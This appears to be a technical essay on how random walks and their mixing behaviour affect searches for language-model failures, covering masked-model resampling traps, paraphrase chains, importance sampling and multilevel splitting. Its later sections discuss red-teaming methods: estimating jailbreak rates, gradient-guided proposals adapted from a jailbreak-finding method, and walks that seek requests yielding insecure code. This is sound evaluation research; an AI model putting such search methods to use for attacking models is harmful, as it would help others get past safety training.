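Both numbers are right. A walk inside A usually moves to another vertex of A, and then its return time is 1. It leaves only if it is at the bridge and takes the bridge, which has probability 1/9,901. In that case the return time is 1 + 99,990,001. The mean is therefore

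1 + 99,990,001/9,901 ≈ 10,100,

as Kac's formula requires. For every return that takes 100 million steps, there are 9,900 that take a single step. The formula describes a walk that has already found A, and a tester's walk usually hasn't.

Conductance gives a better estimate. In equilibrium, a share π(A)Φ(A) of all steps lead out of A. The walk enters A as often as it leaves, so on average

steps from one entry to the next = 1/(π(A)Φ(A)).

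Here that is 10,100 × 9,901, or about 100 million. Rarity and separation each contribute a factor of about ten thousand. Even this estimate can be too low for a walk that starts far away. For example, an ordinary walk on the ring of 2,000 places enters a given half every 2,000 steps on average, but the entries come in bursts as it moves back and forth across the border. From the middle of the other half, it needs about 250,000 steps to reach it.

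The mixing time of this graph gives little indication of how long a walk can take to reach the small part. It is about 14,000 steps, and the worst start is inside the small part, where the walk takes about 10,000 steps to get out. A walk that starts in the large part is within about 0.0002 of π after one step, so by the usual standard it has mixed almost perfectly, but it will probably not see the small part for tens of millions of steps. The bound 4t_mix/π(A) does cover this case, at about 570 million steps, but only because it also includes the rarity of A.

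The relaxation time has the same limitation, because it measures how long a walk takes to leave a small region, while a tester wants to know how long it takes to enter one. Hermon (2023), in *Relaxation times are stationary hitting times of large sets*, proved that for reversible chains the relaxation time equals, up to a constant factor, the longest average time a walk takes to leave a set with at most half of the stationary probability, if it starts in equilibrium within that set. In the example, the walk takes 100 million steps to enter the region, compared with about 10,000 to leave it.

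A long unsuccessful search also barely changes the expected time remaining. Hermon cites an inequality by Aldous and Brown for reversible chains that start in equilibrium. Let m be the expected further time to enter A for a walk that has already missed it for a very long time. The probability that the walk has not entered A after t steps is then β^t for some fixed β below 1, with a relative error of at most the relaxation time divided by m. In the example this error is about 0.01%, so the search is almost exactly like rolling a die with 100 million sides until one particular side comes up. A tester who has walked for 50 million steps without entering A should still expect to need another 100 million.

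### Four kinds of region

Combining rarity with separation gives four cases. The table lists the expected number of steps for a walk that starts outside the region and the expected number of independent draws from π.

| Region | Example | Walk | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, well connected | 1,010 marked vertices in a complete graph of 10,100 | 10 | 10 |
| Common, separated | The far side of the dumbbell | 1 million | 2 |
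| Rare, well connected | One marked vertex in a complete graph of 10,100 | 10,100 | 10,100 |
| Rare, separated | The complete graph of 100 behind one edge | 100 million | 10,100 |

A failure could be rare, separated, both or neither. If many prompts contain arithmetic problems, a model that gets long multiplications wrong has a common, well-connected failure, since an edit can turn one problem into another. If a model's safety training works poorly in French, the failures may be common among its users but separated from a tester who starts in English and changes one word at a time. Failures triggered by a single odd word would be rare but well connected, because one edit can insert the word into almost any prompt. Failures on requests in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits, could be both rare and separated, since a half-encoded request is gibberish. Which description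 fits a real model depends on the walk as well as the model, and can only be determined by measurement.

In the second row, the mixing time governs the search time, because a walk that mixes quickly will find a large region quickly. In the third row, the walk mixes in a single step, but the search still takes 10,100 steps because the region is so small. In the last row, the mixing time limits the delay but does not determine it. Slow mixing therefore hides common failures most reliably, and the claim that it hides rare ones gets the typical case wrong. Users may run into a common failure every day while the tester's walk stays on the wrong side of a bottleneck.

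When a failure is common but separated, the tester should change the starting points or the proposal, which is more efficient than running more steps. When a failure is rare but well connected, a better-mixing walk won't help, and the tester needs either more queries or a different π that gives the region more weight.

Testers can't always draw independently, even though the last column may favor it. They can when π is the deployment distribution and they have a record of real traffic. For a tilted distribution, there is usually no direct way to draw from π, which is the main reason to use a walk.

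### Restarts from varied seeds

Many searches occasionally restart from a new seed prompt. Suppose that at each step, with probability 1%, the tester abandons the walk and continues from a fresh prompt drawn from π. The stationary distribution is still π, but the mixing time is now at most 138 steps on any graph, because by then the walk has restarted at least once with probability 3/4, and a restarted walk is distributed exactly according to π.

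With a restart once in 100 steps, the expected crossing time on the dumbbell falls from a million steps to about 200, because half of the restarts land on the far side. Finding the small part behind one edge takes about a million steps, because only one restart in 10,100 lands there. That is a hundred times faster than without restarts, but a hundred times slower than independent draws. More frequent restarts shorten the search until the tester restarts at every step, which amounts to drawing independently. This removes the separation completely, but the search still takes 10,100 steps because the region is rare.

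This calculation assumes seeds drawn from π. In practice, seeds come from wherever the tester can get them, and what matters is whether any of them lies beyond the bottleneck. Rivera, Sauerwald and Sylvester (2020), in *Multiple Random Walks on Graphs*, compare k walks that run side by side from the worst possible starting points with k walks that start from independent draws from π. They measure how long the walks need to visit every vertex between them. For a dumbbell with n vertices in total, the times are, up to constant factors,

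n²/k from the worst starts, and 2^(−k)·n²/k + (n log n)/k from draws from π.

In the worst case, all k walks start on the same side. They finish k times sooner than one walk but together take k times as many steps per unit of time, so the tester saves no queries. If the starts are drawn from π, the term for crossing the bridge shrinks exponentially with k, because it matters only when all the seeds fall on the same side. For ten seeds, the chance of that is 1 in 512.

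The difference is larger on the ring. Rivera and colleagues find that k walks from the same place visit the whole ring only about log k times faster than one walk. If the walks start at random places, they are faster by a factor of about k²/(log k)². With a thousand walks, these factors are roughly 7 and 20,000, again up to constants. A thousand searches from one seed are therefore a poor substitute for a thousand searches from different seeds. If the unexplored region consists of French prompts, one French seed is enough to reach it, while more English seeds may add almost nothing.

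This shortcut doesn't work for rare regions unless the tester already suspects where they are. A thousand seeds drawn from π have only about a 9% chance of including one in the small part of the example. The tester needs on the order of 1/π(A) seeds to make it likely that one falls in a region A, and that many independent draws would have found the region anyway.

### Why covering every prompt is the wrong goal

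The cover time is the expected number of steps a walk takes to visit every state, starting from the worst state. It is longer than the time to hit any single state because the walk takes a while to reach the last few unvisited states. In a complete graph of 2,000 vertices, a walk finds a given vertex in 1,999 steps on average but takes about 16,300 to visit every vertex.

Trying every prompt would find every failure, apart from those that occur only on some runs. But covering n states takes at least n − 1 steps, and usually more. Rivera and colleagues prove that on any graph with n vertices, k walks that start from draws from π need at least a constant times n log n steps in total to cover it, as long as k is not itself of that order. Running walks in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the number of queries. Prompt space is so large that using a billion walks instead of one makes no practical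 difference to covering it.

A tester also doesn't need full coverage, because a failure region usually contains many prompts and finding one of them is enough to reveal it. Suppose the failures of interest fall into 1,000 regions, each with a stationary probability of at least 1/10,000. Then 116,000 independent draws have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing any given region, so they have more than a 99% chance of hitting all of them.

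A walk can give a similar guarantee. Let T be its largest expected hitting time over all of these regions and all starting points. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the walk misses a given region for 2T steps is at most 1/2, and the same holds for the next 2T steps, wherever the walk is by then. After 34T steps, the probability that it has missed that region is at most 1/2^17, so the probability that it has hit all 1,000 regions is more than 99%. T includes the time needed to get through any bottlenecks, and it can be enormous if the walk mixes slowly. Still, neither guarantee depends directly on the number of prompts.

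The number of regions matters little. A million regions of the same minimum size, which would have to overlap, would require only about 60% more draws than a thousand. The minimum size matters far more, since a smallest region one tenth the size requires ten times as many draws. Before choosing the length of a search, a tester therefore has to decide how small a failure region must be to be acceptable to miss.

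## How random walks behave on text

One random walk on text is simple enough to solve by hand, like the graphs so far, though most are not. At each step, this walk picks a random position in the prompt and replaces the token there with one drawn uniformly from the vocabulary.

Take prompts of 20 tokens and the vocabulary of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. With 30,522 tokens to choose from, there are about 5 × 10^89 such prompts. The starting prompt stops mattering once the walk has picked every position at least once. With n positions, the walk misses a given one for t steps with probability at most e^(−t/n), so it misses any of them with probability at most n·e^(−t/n). Therefore

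t_mix(ε) ≤ n(ln n + ln(1/ε)),

which is 88 steps for n = 20 and ε = 1/4.

But nearly everything this walk visits is gibberish. Suppose, generously, that fluent text allowed 1,000 choices for every token. Then 10^60 prompts of 20 tokens would be fluent, or about one in 5 × 10^29 of all 20-token prompts. A walk in equilibrium would need more than 10^29 steps for a 50% chance of visiting one. Fast mixing therefore doesn't help a tester who wants prompts that ordinary users might type.

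### Resampling from a language model

A walk can stay closer to fluent text if a language model supplies the replacements. Masked language models, such as BERT, fill in hidden tokens based on the text on both sides. In *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak*, Wang and Cho (2019) generated text with BERT by hiding one token at a time and using the model to fill the gap. The results were diverse and fairly fluent. Physicists call this kind of walk Glauber dynamics, and statisticians call it Gibbs sampling.

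Sana, Wolf and colleagues analyse how fast it mixes in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*. Each step picks one of the n positions at random, hides its token and draws a new token a with probability

p(a) = e^(s(a)/τ) / (sum of e^(s(b)/τ) over all tokens b).

Here s(a) is the model's score for token a at that position, given all the other tokens, and τ is the temperature. At temperature 1, the walk uses the model's own probabilities. A token that scores 2 points higher than another is about 7 times as likely to be picked at temperature 1, 55 times as likely at temperature 0.5, and 1.2 times as likely at temperature 10. At low temperatures the walk nearly always picks the top-scoring token, and at very high temperatures it is close to the uniform walk.

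Every token has some chance of being drawn, including the one already there. The walk can therefore reach any text and doesn't cycle, so it has a unique stationary distribution. How quickly it converges to that distribution depends on how strongly the tokens influence each other.

### A condition for fast mixing

Let c_ij measure the influence of position j on position i. It is the largest total variation distance between the model's distributions for position i in two contexts that differ only at j. Add up c_ij over all j to get the total influence on position i, and let α be the largest such total. If α is below 1, then

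t_mix(ε) ≤ (n/(1 − α))(ln n + ln(1/ε)).

In the uniform walk, the tokens don't influence each other, so α is 0 and the bound is again 88 steps. With α = 1/2, the bound doubles to 176 steps.

The proof runs two copies of the walk from different texts. Both copies resample the same position at each step, and they draw the same token as often as their two distributions allow. If each position differs between the copies with probability at most D before a step, the resampled position differs with probability at most αD afterwards. Each position has a one in n chance of being picked, so each step multiplies the bound D by 1 − (1 − α)/n. If one copy starts in equilibrium, the probability that the copies still differ anywhere is an upper bound on the other copy's distance from equilibrium.

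(The paper's own proof counts the expected number of differing positions. This strictly requires a limit on the total influence that each position has on the others, instead of the influence it receives. Following the positions separately, as above, gives the same bound under the stated condition.)

A higher temperature helps because it makes the model's distributions flatter, which weakens the influence of each token on the rest.

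### A condition for slow mixing

The second theorem concerns a set of texts B that is hard to leave. Suppose that wherever a single change could take the walk out of B, the current token is the model's top choice, and every replacement that leads out scores at least Δ points less. Each of these replacements has probability at most e^(−Δ/τ). There are fewer of them than tokens in the vocabulary, whose size is V, so the walk leaves B at the next step with probability at most V·e^(−Δ/τ). The conductance of B is therefore no higher than this either. If B has at most half of the stationary probability, the conductance bound gives

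t_mix ≥ e^(Δ/τ)/(4V).

Neither theorem requires the walk to be reversible.

### The crossover between slow and fast

Sana and colleagues ran pairs of walks on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to find where real models switch from one behaviour to the other. Each pair started from unrelated passages of web text and used the coupling described above. At low temperatures the pairs failed to meet within 10,000 steps, and at high temperatures they met quickly. The boundary lay around 1.5 to 2, and somewhat higher for longer texts. The researchers call this a phase transition in their abstract, but the change was gradual and did not become sharper as the texts got longer.

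Pairs of coupled walks that meet quickly are good evidence of fast mixing, at least from ordinary starting texts, but a failure to meet is weaker evidence of slow mixing, because a better coupling might have brought the walks together sooner.

For BERT, Sana and colleagues also used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They measured how long the walk took to reach a fixed distance from the embedding of its first sentence. At temperature 1.4, this time grew in proportion to n log n, as the fast-mixing theorem would suggest.

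But distance from the start is only a proxy for mixing, because a walk can move far from its first sentence and then get stuck in another one. At temperature 1, the embedding distances also looked consistent with fast mixing, yet walks on BERT repeatedly got stuck at that temperature.

### Traps

Sana and colleagues studied 30 walks on BERT of 10,000 steps each and recorded a trap whenever the embedding barely moved over a window of 300 steps. They found 17 traps, which lasted 671 steps on average and 4,950 at most. Together the traps took up about 4% of all steps.

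The longest-lasting trap was a string of 15 full stops. Another, the sentence "it has been used as the theme song for jesus christ superstar," lasted 650 steps. In four of the 17 traps, including these two, every token was the model's highest-scoring option, as the slow-mixing theorem requires. In the other 13, at least one token was not, but the walk still got stuck. One of these was a sentence about scoring in which winners got 2 points and losers 1. BERT scored "while" and "would" lower than some alternatives, but the rest of the sentence was so stable that the walk stayed there for 1,200 steps.

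Some traps were families of similar sentences. One walk spent more than 3,000 steps among sentences that gave a place's population density per square mile, changing the details but keeping the template. A test that looks for walks that have nearly stopped can miss larger regions of this kind, because a walk can keep moving inside one without leaving, as it can on one side of the dumbbell. The 4% figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the time the walks were confined.

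Sana and colleagues also examined texts of 100 tokens in which at least 90 were exclamation marks. They sampled 200 texts with exactly 90 and calculated the expected change in the number of exclamation marks at the next step. It was positive for every text at both temperatures, 0.5 and 1. They treat this as proof that the time to escape grows exponentially with length. That seems too strong, because they sampled a tiny fraction of the texts with exactly 90 exclamation marks and tested only one length, but the results do suggest that these texts are very hard for the walk to leave.

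The walks could still change topic. Sana and colleagues started 50 of them from sentences about health, sport, science, food or technology and used another model to score the topic at intervals. In the walks that started from food, the average food score fell from 0.83 to 0.04 in 10,000 steps. Politics scored above the level expected from uniform guessing at least once in 46 of the 50 walks, but this is a weak test because each walk was scored about 50 times. Walks on RoBERTa tended to settle in news-like or multilingual fragments, while those on the newer ModernBERT settled more often in instructions or code. The model a tester chooses to propose changes can therefore affect which prompts the search reaches.

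### Where the theorems and the data part

| Temperature | Observation |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | The text hardly changes in 10,000 steps |
| 0.1 | The text stays close to the first passage for thousands of steps |
| 1 | Topics change, but BERT has traps of up to 4,950 steps |
| 1.5 to 2 | Pairs of walks on RoBERTa start to meet within 10,000 steps |
| Above 2 | The text becomes nonsense |
| About 11 | The fast-mixing theorem may start to apply to BERT |

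The last row gives direct estimates of α on a sentence of 14 tokens, which were 1.04 at temperature 10 and 0.94 at temperature 11. The true values may be higher because Sana and colleagues could check only a sample of the possible contexts. The theorem thus requires a temperature several times higher than the one at which walks already seem to mix fast. This is probably because α depends on the worst context. In a coherent sentence, changing one word can completely change the model's prediction for another, but a high-temperature walk spends most of its time in incoherent text, where a token has much less influence on its neighbours.

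The slow-mixing theorem is just as loose in the other direction. For the string of full stops, Δ was 7.46, so the lower bound at temperature 1 is e^7.46/(4 × 30,522), or about 0.014 steps, whereas the trap lasted 4,950 steps. Much of the gap comes from the factor V, which treats every wrong token as equally likely as the best alternative. BERT gave the current token a probability of at least 0.997 at every position, so the conductance of the string is at most 0.003, which raises the lower bound to 83 steps. This is still too low, partly because a walk that replaces one full stop will usually put it back.

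The theorem is more informative at low temperatures. At temperature 0.1, the same Δ would give a lower bound of more than 10^27 steps, if the string had at most half the stationary probability.

### Phrases that single changes cannot leave

Earlier work also described traps, such as the phrase "Papua New Guinea" in *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022). Once a walk has produced this phrase, it is unlikely to change any of its words, because the other two make each one almost certain. Another country's name might fit the sentence equally well, but the walk would have to pass through a mixture of the two names to reach it.

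Some of their walks stayed on the same sentence for 5,000 consecutive epochs. An epoch has as many updates as the sentence has tokens, so 5,000 epochs is 55,000 updates for an 11-token sentence. The newer study's runs of 10,000 steps were too short to reveal a trap of this length, and its maximum of 4,950 may reflect the length of the runs more than the behavior of BERT.

As a remedy, Yamakoshi and colleagues restarted the walk from fully hidden text with a probability of 0.001 per epoch. By the argument for restarts in the last section, this guarantees a mixing time of at most 1,386 epochs. But the restarts change the walk's stationary distribution because they don't draw from it. A text that the walk seldom reaches within a few thousand epochs of a restart will have little probability under the new distribution, even if it had a high probability under the old one.

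Another remedy is to resample several tokens together. Li, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Generative Masked Language Modeling*, study a toy model of language in which a cluster of positions strongly depend on each other. If each update redraws a block large enough to contain the whole cluster, the walk soon reaches the most likely state. If the walk instead updates all positions at once but draws each independently of the others' new values, it can remain stuck for a time that grows exponentially with the size of the cluster. The benefit therefore comes from choosing the new words jointly, which gets harder as the block grows. A block of three words would be enough for "Papua New Guinea", but turning a French prompt into an English one might require redrawing the whole prompt together.

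### Local probabilities that fit no joint distribution

BERT gives probabilities for each token in its context, but these need not be consistent with any single distribution over sentences. BERT's walk therefore can't be described as sampling from BERT's own distribution, because BERT doesn't define one. Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021), in *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis–Hastings*, show this with a language of two tokens and sentences of length two. A model can learn that the second token almost determines the first, while the first has no bearing on the second. No joint distribution allows this, because statistical dependence is always mutual.

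Sana and colleagues check real models with what they call the rectangle test. Suppose we want to change the start of a sentence about pets from "Brown cats" to "White dogs". We can change the colour first or the animal first. For each change, we take the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability for the new token to its probability for the old token in the same context. We then add the two logarithms on each route. If a joint distribution existed, both sums would equal the logarithm of the ratio of the final sentence's probability to the first sentence's, so their difference δ would be zero.

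In 300 rectangles for each of five masked models, the average size of δ was between 0.64 and 0.80, so the two routes typically disagreed by a factor of about two. Larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did no better than smaller ones. For the control, GPT-2, which generates text from left to right, δ was exactly zero. It had to be zero because Sana and colleagues calculated GPT-2's ratios from the joint probability of the whole sentence, which is the product of its token probabilities. The control confirms that the test works, but it isn't evidence that GPT-2 is a better model of language.

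Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, had found gaps of similar size in RoBERTa with a related test. They attribute the problem to masked models supplying more free numbers than a joint distribution has. A left-to-right model supplies exactly the right number, but for 20-token sentences a masked model supplies about 20 times as many, even if it only ever predicts one hidden token, and nothing in its training forces those numbers to agree. The problem also affects much larger models. When the researchers hid different parts of the same multiple-choice question from UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, two of its distributions favoured different answers 14% of the time on average.

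The probability of going around the test's rectangle in one direction is e^δ times the probability of going around it in the other. In a reversible walk the two are equal, so a nonzero δ proves that the walk isn't reversible. The theorem that equates mixing times with hitting times of large sets then doesn't apply in its simple form.

Goyal and colleagues make the walk reversible by adding a Metropolis–Hastings step, with a target distribution that depends on the sum of the model's token scores. Yamakoshi and colleagues found that this made the text worse. Readers rated its short sentences about 15 points lower on a 100-point scale of naturalness, and its word frequencies were further from those of BERT's training text. The texts that scored best under the target were often repetitive or full of phrases like "Papua New Guinea". Reversibility therefore helps a tester little if the target distribution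 favours the wrong texts.

### Rewriting the whole text

A tester today would more likely ask a large language model to rewrite the entire prompt. If the model is given only the latest version each time, the rewrites also form a Markov chain. A single step can replace any number of words, so one step could take the chain out of a trap that holds a single-token walk, but in practice the chain often gets stuck in other traps.

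Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase the same text 15 times in a row. The models, which included GPT-4o and others with up to 72 billion parameters, tended to alternate between two versions. Even when prompted to vary the grammar, GPT-4o-mini produced texts that differed by only 0.33 from those two rounds earlier, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.68 for a direct paraphrase. Raising the temperature eventually produced nonsense rather than breaking the cycle. However, Wang and colleagues kept the most probable of ten candidates in each round, which removes much of the randomness that could break a cycle.

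Results are more mixed with ordinary sampling. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rephrase sentences 500 times. Depending on the source of the sentences, 66% to 76% of the walks were still producing new sentences in the last 50 steps, while 5% to 11% had narrowed to three or fewer.

Geng and colleagues also estimated a spectral gap from the sentences that each walk visited most often, treating all others as a single state. The average gap was between 0.30 and 0.41. They call this narrow, but it would mean a relaxation time of only about three steps, even though the walks clearly had not settled. Merging the rare sentences into one state hides any slow movement among them.

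A model that must preserve meaning has a good reason to stay close to the original text. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed this constraint by asking models to mutate short programs and accepting every valid result. In 300 steps, the median walk visited about 10 program structures, against 143 for a standard method that replaces random parts of the program. The number depended heavily on the wording of the request. Walks averaged 1.7 structures when the request was for "a small mutation" and 140 when it was for "exploratory modifications". The number also varied by model, and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning reached up to 225.

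Unlike the uniform walk on tokens, the random method in this experiment produced only valid programs, because it followed the grammar of a small programming language. No comparably simple set of rules separates fluent English from gibberish, so testers need a model to propose changes.

### From stuck walks to missed failures

These results make it plausible that a walk confined to fluent text mixes slowly if it changes one token at a time. At temperature 1, the walk can stay in one sentence for thousands of steps, and temperatures high enough to move it elsewhere also tend to ruin the text. But the measurements come from masked models with at most a few hundred million parameters, and mostly from short texts. Real prompts can be far longer, and the RoBERTa experiment suggests that the walk needs a higher temperature to mix quickly on longer texts.

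Work with newer models hasn't filled this gap. In *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026) run a similar walk with models of 8 and 32 billion parameters, but resample whole items, such as the answers to related questions, instead of tokens. They report better answers than from a single pass. However, they say they chose the burn-in by rule of thumb, without formally checking convergence, so their results don't show how fast the walk mixes.

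More importantly, none of these studies searched for failures. A trap in prompt space hides a failure only if the prompts inside the trap don't trigger it. A walk that always keeps the phrase "Papua New Guinea" might still turn a question about the country's capital into one about its gold mines, and so get a different kind of response. A walk that never repeats a sentence may get the same refusal every time. To learn whether slow mixing hides failures, a tester could start walks inside and outside a known failure region and count how often they cross its boundary.

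## Random walks used to find and measure failures

Several research groups use random walks to find failures in language models. Some want the failures themselves, as test cases or training data, while others want to know how likely a failure is. *SCARCE* (2026) makes this distinction for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. An attack generator can show that a jailbreak exists, but not how often realistic users would produce one. To estimate that rate, a walk has to mix well enough to visit failures and ordinary prompts in the right proportions.

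### Importance sampling

Suppose one prompt in a million makes a model fail. A tester who draws prompts from the ordinary distribution p waits a million draws on average for one failure. Importance sampling draws from another distribution q, under which failures are more common, and corrects for the exaggeration afterwards:

P(failure) = average, over draws x from q, of (p(x)/q(x))·1[x fails],

where 1[x fails] is 1 if x fails and 0 otherwise. If q makes every failing prompt 20,000 times as likely as p does, 10,000 draws contain about 200 failures. Each counts as 1/20,000 of a failure, so the estimate is 200/(10,000 × 20,000), or one in a million.

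The formula is right on average for any q that gives every failing prompt some probability, but a single run can be badly wrong. Suppose q makes half of the failures 40,000 times as likely and the other half a thousand times less likely. Nearly every run of 10,000 draws will then give an estimate of about half the true rate. About one run in 200,000 will include a failure from the second half, which counts as a thousand failures and raises the estimate to 10%.

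A good q reduces the number of samples needed. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling on responses to harmful requests, and on most requests in their benchmark, 1,000 weighted samples gave nearly the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones.

### The tilted distribution

A common choice for q is the tilted distribution,

q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(s(x)/T),

where ∝ means "proportional to", s(x) is a score that rises as x comes closer to failure, and the temperature T sets the strength of the tilt. As Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out, this q makes the average score, minus T times the divergence of q from p, as large as possible. It is therefore the gentlest change to p that reaches a given average score.

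If failing prompts score 10 and all others score 0, the one-in-a-million failures from the earlier example make up 2.2% of q at T = 1, or about one draw in 46. At T = 0.5, they make up 99.8%.

A tester who only wants failures might lower T further. For measurement this backfires, even if the walk mixes perfectly. The weight p(x)/q(x) involves a sum over all prompts, which is too long to compute, so Wu and Hilton estimate that sum from the walk's own visits. The estimated failure rate then works out as

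(sum of exp(−s(x)/T) over visits to failing prompts) / (sum of exp(−s(x)/T) over all visits).

The estimate is 0 if the walk never finds a failure and 1 if it never leaves the failure region. At T = 0.25 in the example, ordinary prompts have a total probability of only about four in a trillion under q, so a walk of any practical length would visit only failures and give an estimated failure rate of 100%.

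Low temperatures also slow the walk down. Suppose two groups of failing prompts both score 10, and every path between them goes through prompts that score 5. If all these prompts are equally likely under p and the proposal is symmetric, the Metropolis–Hastings rule accepts the drop with probability e^(−5/T), which is about 1 in 150 at T = 1 and 1 in 500 million at T = 0.25. A series of smaller drops is no more likely to be accepted, because their probabilities multiply.

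Raising the temperature T lowers only the barriers that come from the score. For example, prompts that mix French and English are improbable under p itself, so the barrier between French prompts and English prompts remains at any temperature.

The score also has to reflect how close a prompt is to causing a failure. If it only records whether a failure occurred, all other prompts get the same score, and nothing guides the walk toward a failure. Dorman and colleagues recommend a smoother substitute, such as the number of words in a response that suggest it is unsafe. How well the walk works then depends on this substitute, since failures that don't contain the expected words get no extra weight.

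### Rare tokens in small models

Wu and Hilton test their walk on failures whose true probability they know. They ask how often a random input makes a small language model output one particular token next. The models have one, two or four layers. The inputs are 21 to 34 tokens long and come from eight distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and English words in random order.

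The tokens in these inputs are independent of each other, so there are no phrases like "Papua New Guinea" whose tokens tend to occur together under p. Any barriers therefore come from the score. A walk on real prompts would run into barriers from both p and the score.

Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities by running 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs for each model and distribution. They chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. The measurements are still somewhat noisy, since a token with probability 10^−9 turns up only about four times. Each estimation method had a budget of about 2^16 (65,536) model calls, and independent draws would rarely produce any of the targets within that budget.

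The walk's score is the target token's logit, the raw number the model assigns to a token before turning it into a probability. To propose a change, the walk picks a random position and uses the logit's gradient to predict how each replacement token would change the logit. It then draws a replacement, favouring tokens that are common under p and should raise the logit. Wu and Hilton adapted this step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method for finding jailbreaks. The Metropolis–Hastings ratio corrects for the bias in these proposals.

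They ran 32 walks in parallel and discarded the first 1,024 steps of each as burn-in. The next 2,048 steps of each walk, added up across all 32, used exactly the whole budget, so the burn-in put the total 50% over budget.

The closest alternative also tilts p towards the target, but treats each position separately. This lets it draw inputs independently, without a walk, but it misses effects that depend on combinations of tokens. The other two methods use activation extrapolation, which doesn't search for failing inputs. It fits a distribution to the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target. The simpler version fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. The other splits each of 65,536 recorded activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part.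 This gives 4.3 billion artificial activations with almost no extra computation, but it assumes that the two parts are independent.

Wu and Hilton score an estimate r of a true probability p by p/r − ln(p/r) − 1. A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. These are the averages over the eight distributions:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
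|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Tilted independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The walk was the only method that did not get worse between the smallest and the largest model. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Judging by the squared errors of the logarithms, the walk's estimates for the largest model were still typically off by a factor of about 5, compared with 14 for the constant guess.

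The tuned temperatures suggest that mixing was a problem. Wu and Hilton tried nine values between 0.2 and 5 for each model and distribution, and none of the 24 tuned walks used a value below 0.67. At 0.67, a barrier of height 5 slows crossing by a factor of about 1,700, which might still let a walk of 3,072 steps get across. At 0.2, the factor would be about 70 billion. The walk did worse than the tilted independent tokens in all nine cases where the tuned temperature was above 2, but better in 12 of the other 15. Perhaps colder walks got stuck in those nine cases, so tuning selected a tilt too weak to help much. But the logits may instead vary more in some distributions than in others, and the experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

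Wu and Hilton compared the results of their 32 walks with the truth and did not check whether the walks agreed with each other. Comparing with the truth is a better test, but it is possible only for failures common enough to show up in a few billion samples, and a tester who can draw that many samples hardly needs the walk.

### Measuring without finding

Many of the estimates were exactly 0, because the search never found an input that produced the target. The scoring formula would give these an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a real tester doesn't have the true probabilities needed to fit such a curve. The losses in the table therefore make methods that often estimate 0 look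 somewhat better than they should.

Parulekar and Liu work with the same models but replace the tilt with multilevel splitting. This method starts with many random states, keeps those with the highest scores, copies them to restore the original number, and moves the copies with a short Metropolis–Hastings walk that rejects any move to a score below the current threshold. It then repeats this with a higher threshold. The estimated probability is the product of the shares that survive each round. If a tenth survives every time, six rounds reach a probability of one in a million. With 1,000 states per round, that takes 5,500 evaluations if each survivor stays in the set and every new state needs one evaluation.

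Splitting reduces the need to guess a temperature, but the short walks still have to mix above each threshold. Engineers call the method subset simulation. Kanjilal and Bect (2026) warn in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* that when there are several separate failure regions, the walks can get trapped in one part of the space and give wrong probabilities. The same could happen in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, which uses subset simulation on prompts. If all the prompts that survive an early round are in English, later rounds may never reach a failure in French, however common it is.

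Parulekar and Liu run their walk on the model's activations, which vary continuously, so the walk can move in small steps and its estimate is rarely zero. When the error measure penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the walk was more accurate than the method that recombines activations for the one-layer and four-layer models, and nearly tied with it for the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombining activations could do better because it tends to overestimate. Neither method produces a prompt that causes a failure, and the walk is only as accurate as its fitted model of which activations are normal.

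But measuring without finding can work even where no known search would succeed. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. No known search can find an input with a given hash, and near misses would give a walk no guidance. Yet if we treat the hash as random, we can easily estimate the probability of any given output as about 1 in 2^256. In principle, a model could have a failure that only this kind of trigger sets off. The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did the work, says it did not try more advanced samplers because it is more interested in methods that don't depend on search.

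### Insecure code from harmless requests

*SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a random walk to produce failures rather than measure them. The walk's states are ordinary requests for Python code, such as a web application that looks up users in a database. A request counts as a failure when Semgrep, a program that scans code without running it, detects a security weakness in the resulting code.

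These failures are not rare. Even when asked for secure code and told which weaknesses to avoid, the leading models wrote code with detectable weaknesses 23% of the time on the 250 test prompts. The walks start from 250 other prompts that had already led to insecure code, ten for each of 25 common types of weakness.

The intended target distribution weights each prompt by the probability that a user sends it times the probability that it fails. Einstein and colleagues treat all fluent prompts as equally likely, which leaves only the failure probability. They estimate this by running each prompt repeatedly until the estimate's standard deviation is about 0.12. The resulting distribution favors failing prompts only mildly, since a prompt that fails 90% of the time gets only nine times the weight of one that fails 10% of the time. That ratio corresponds to a barrier of height 2.2 at T = 1.

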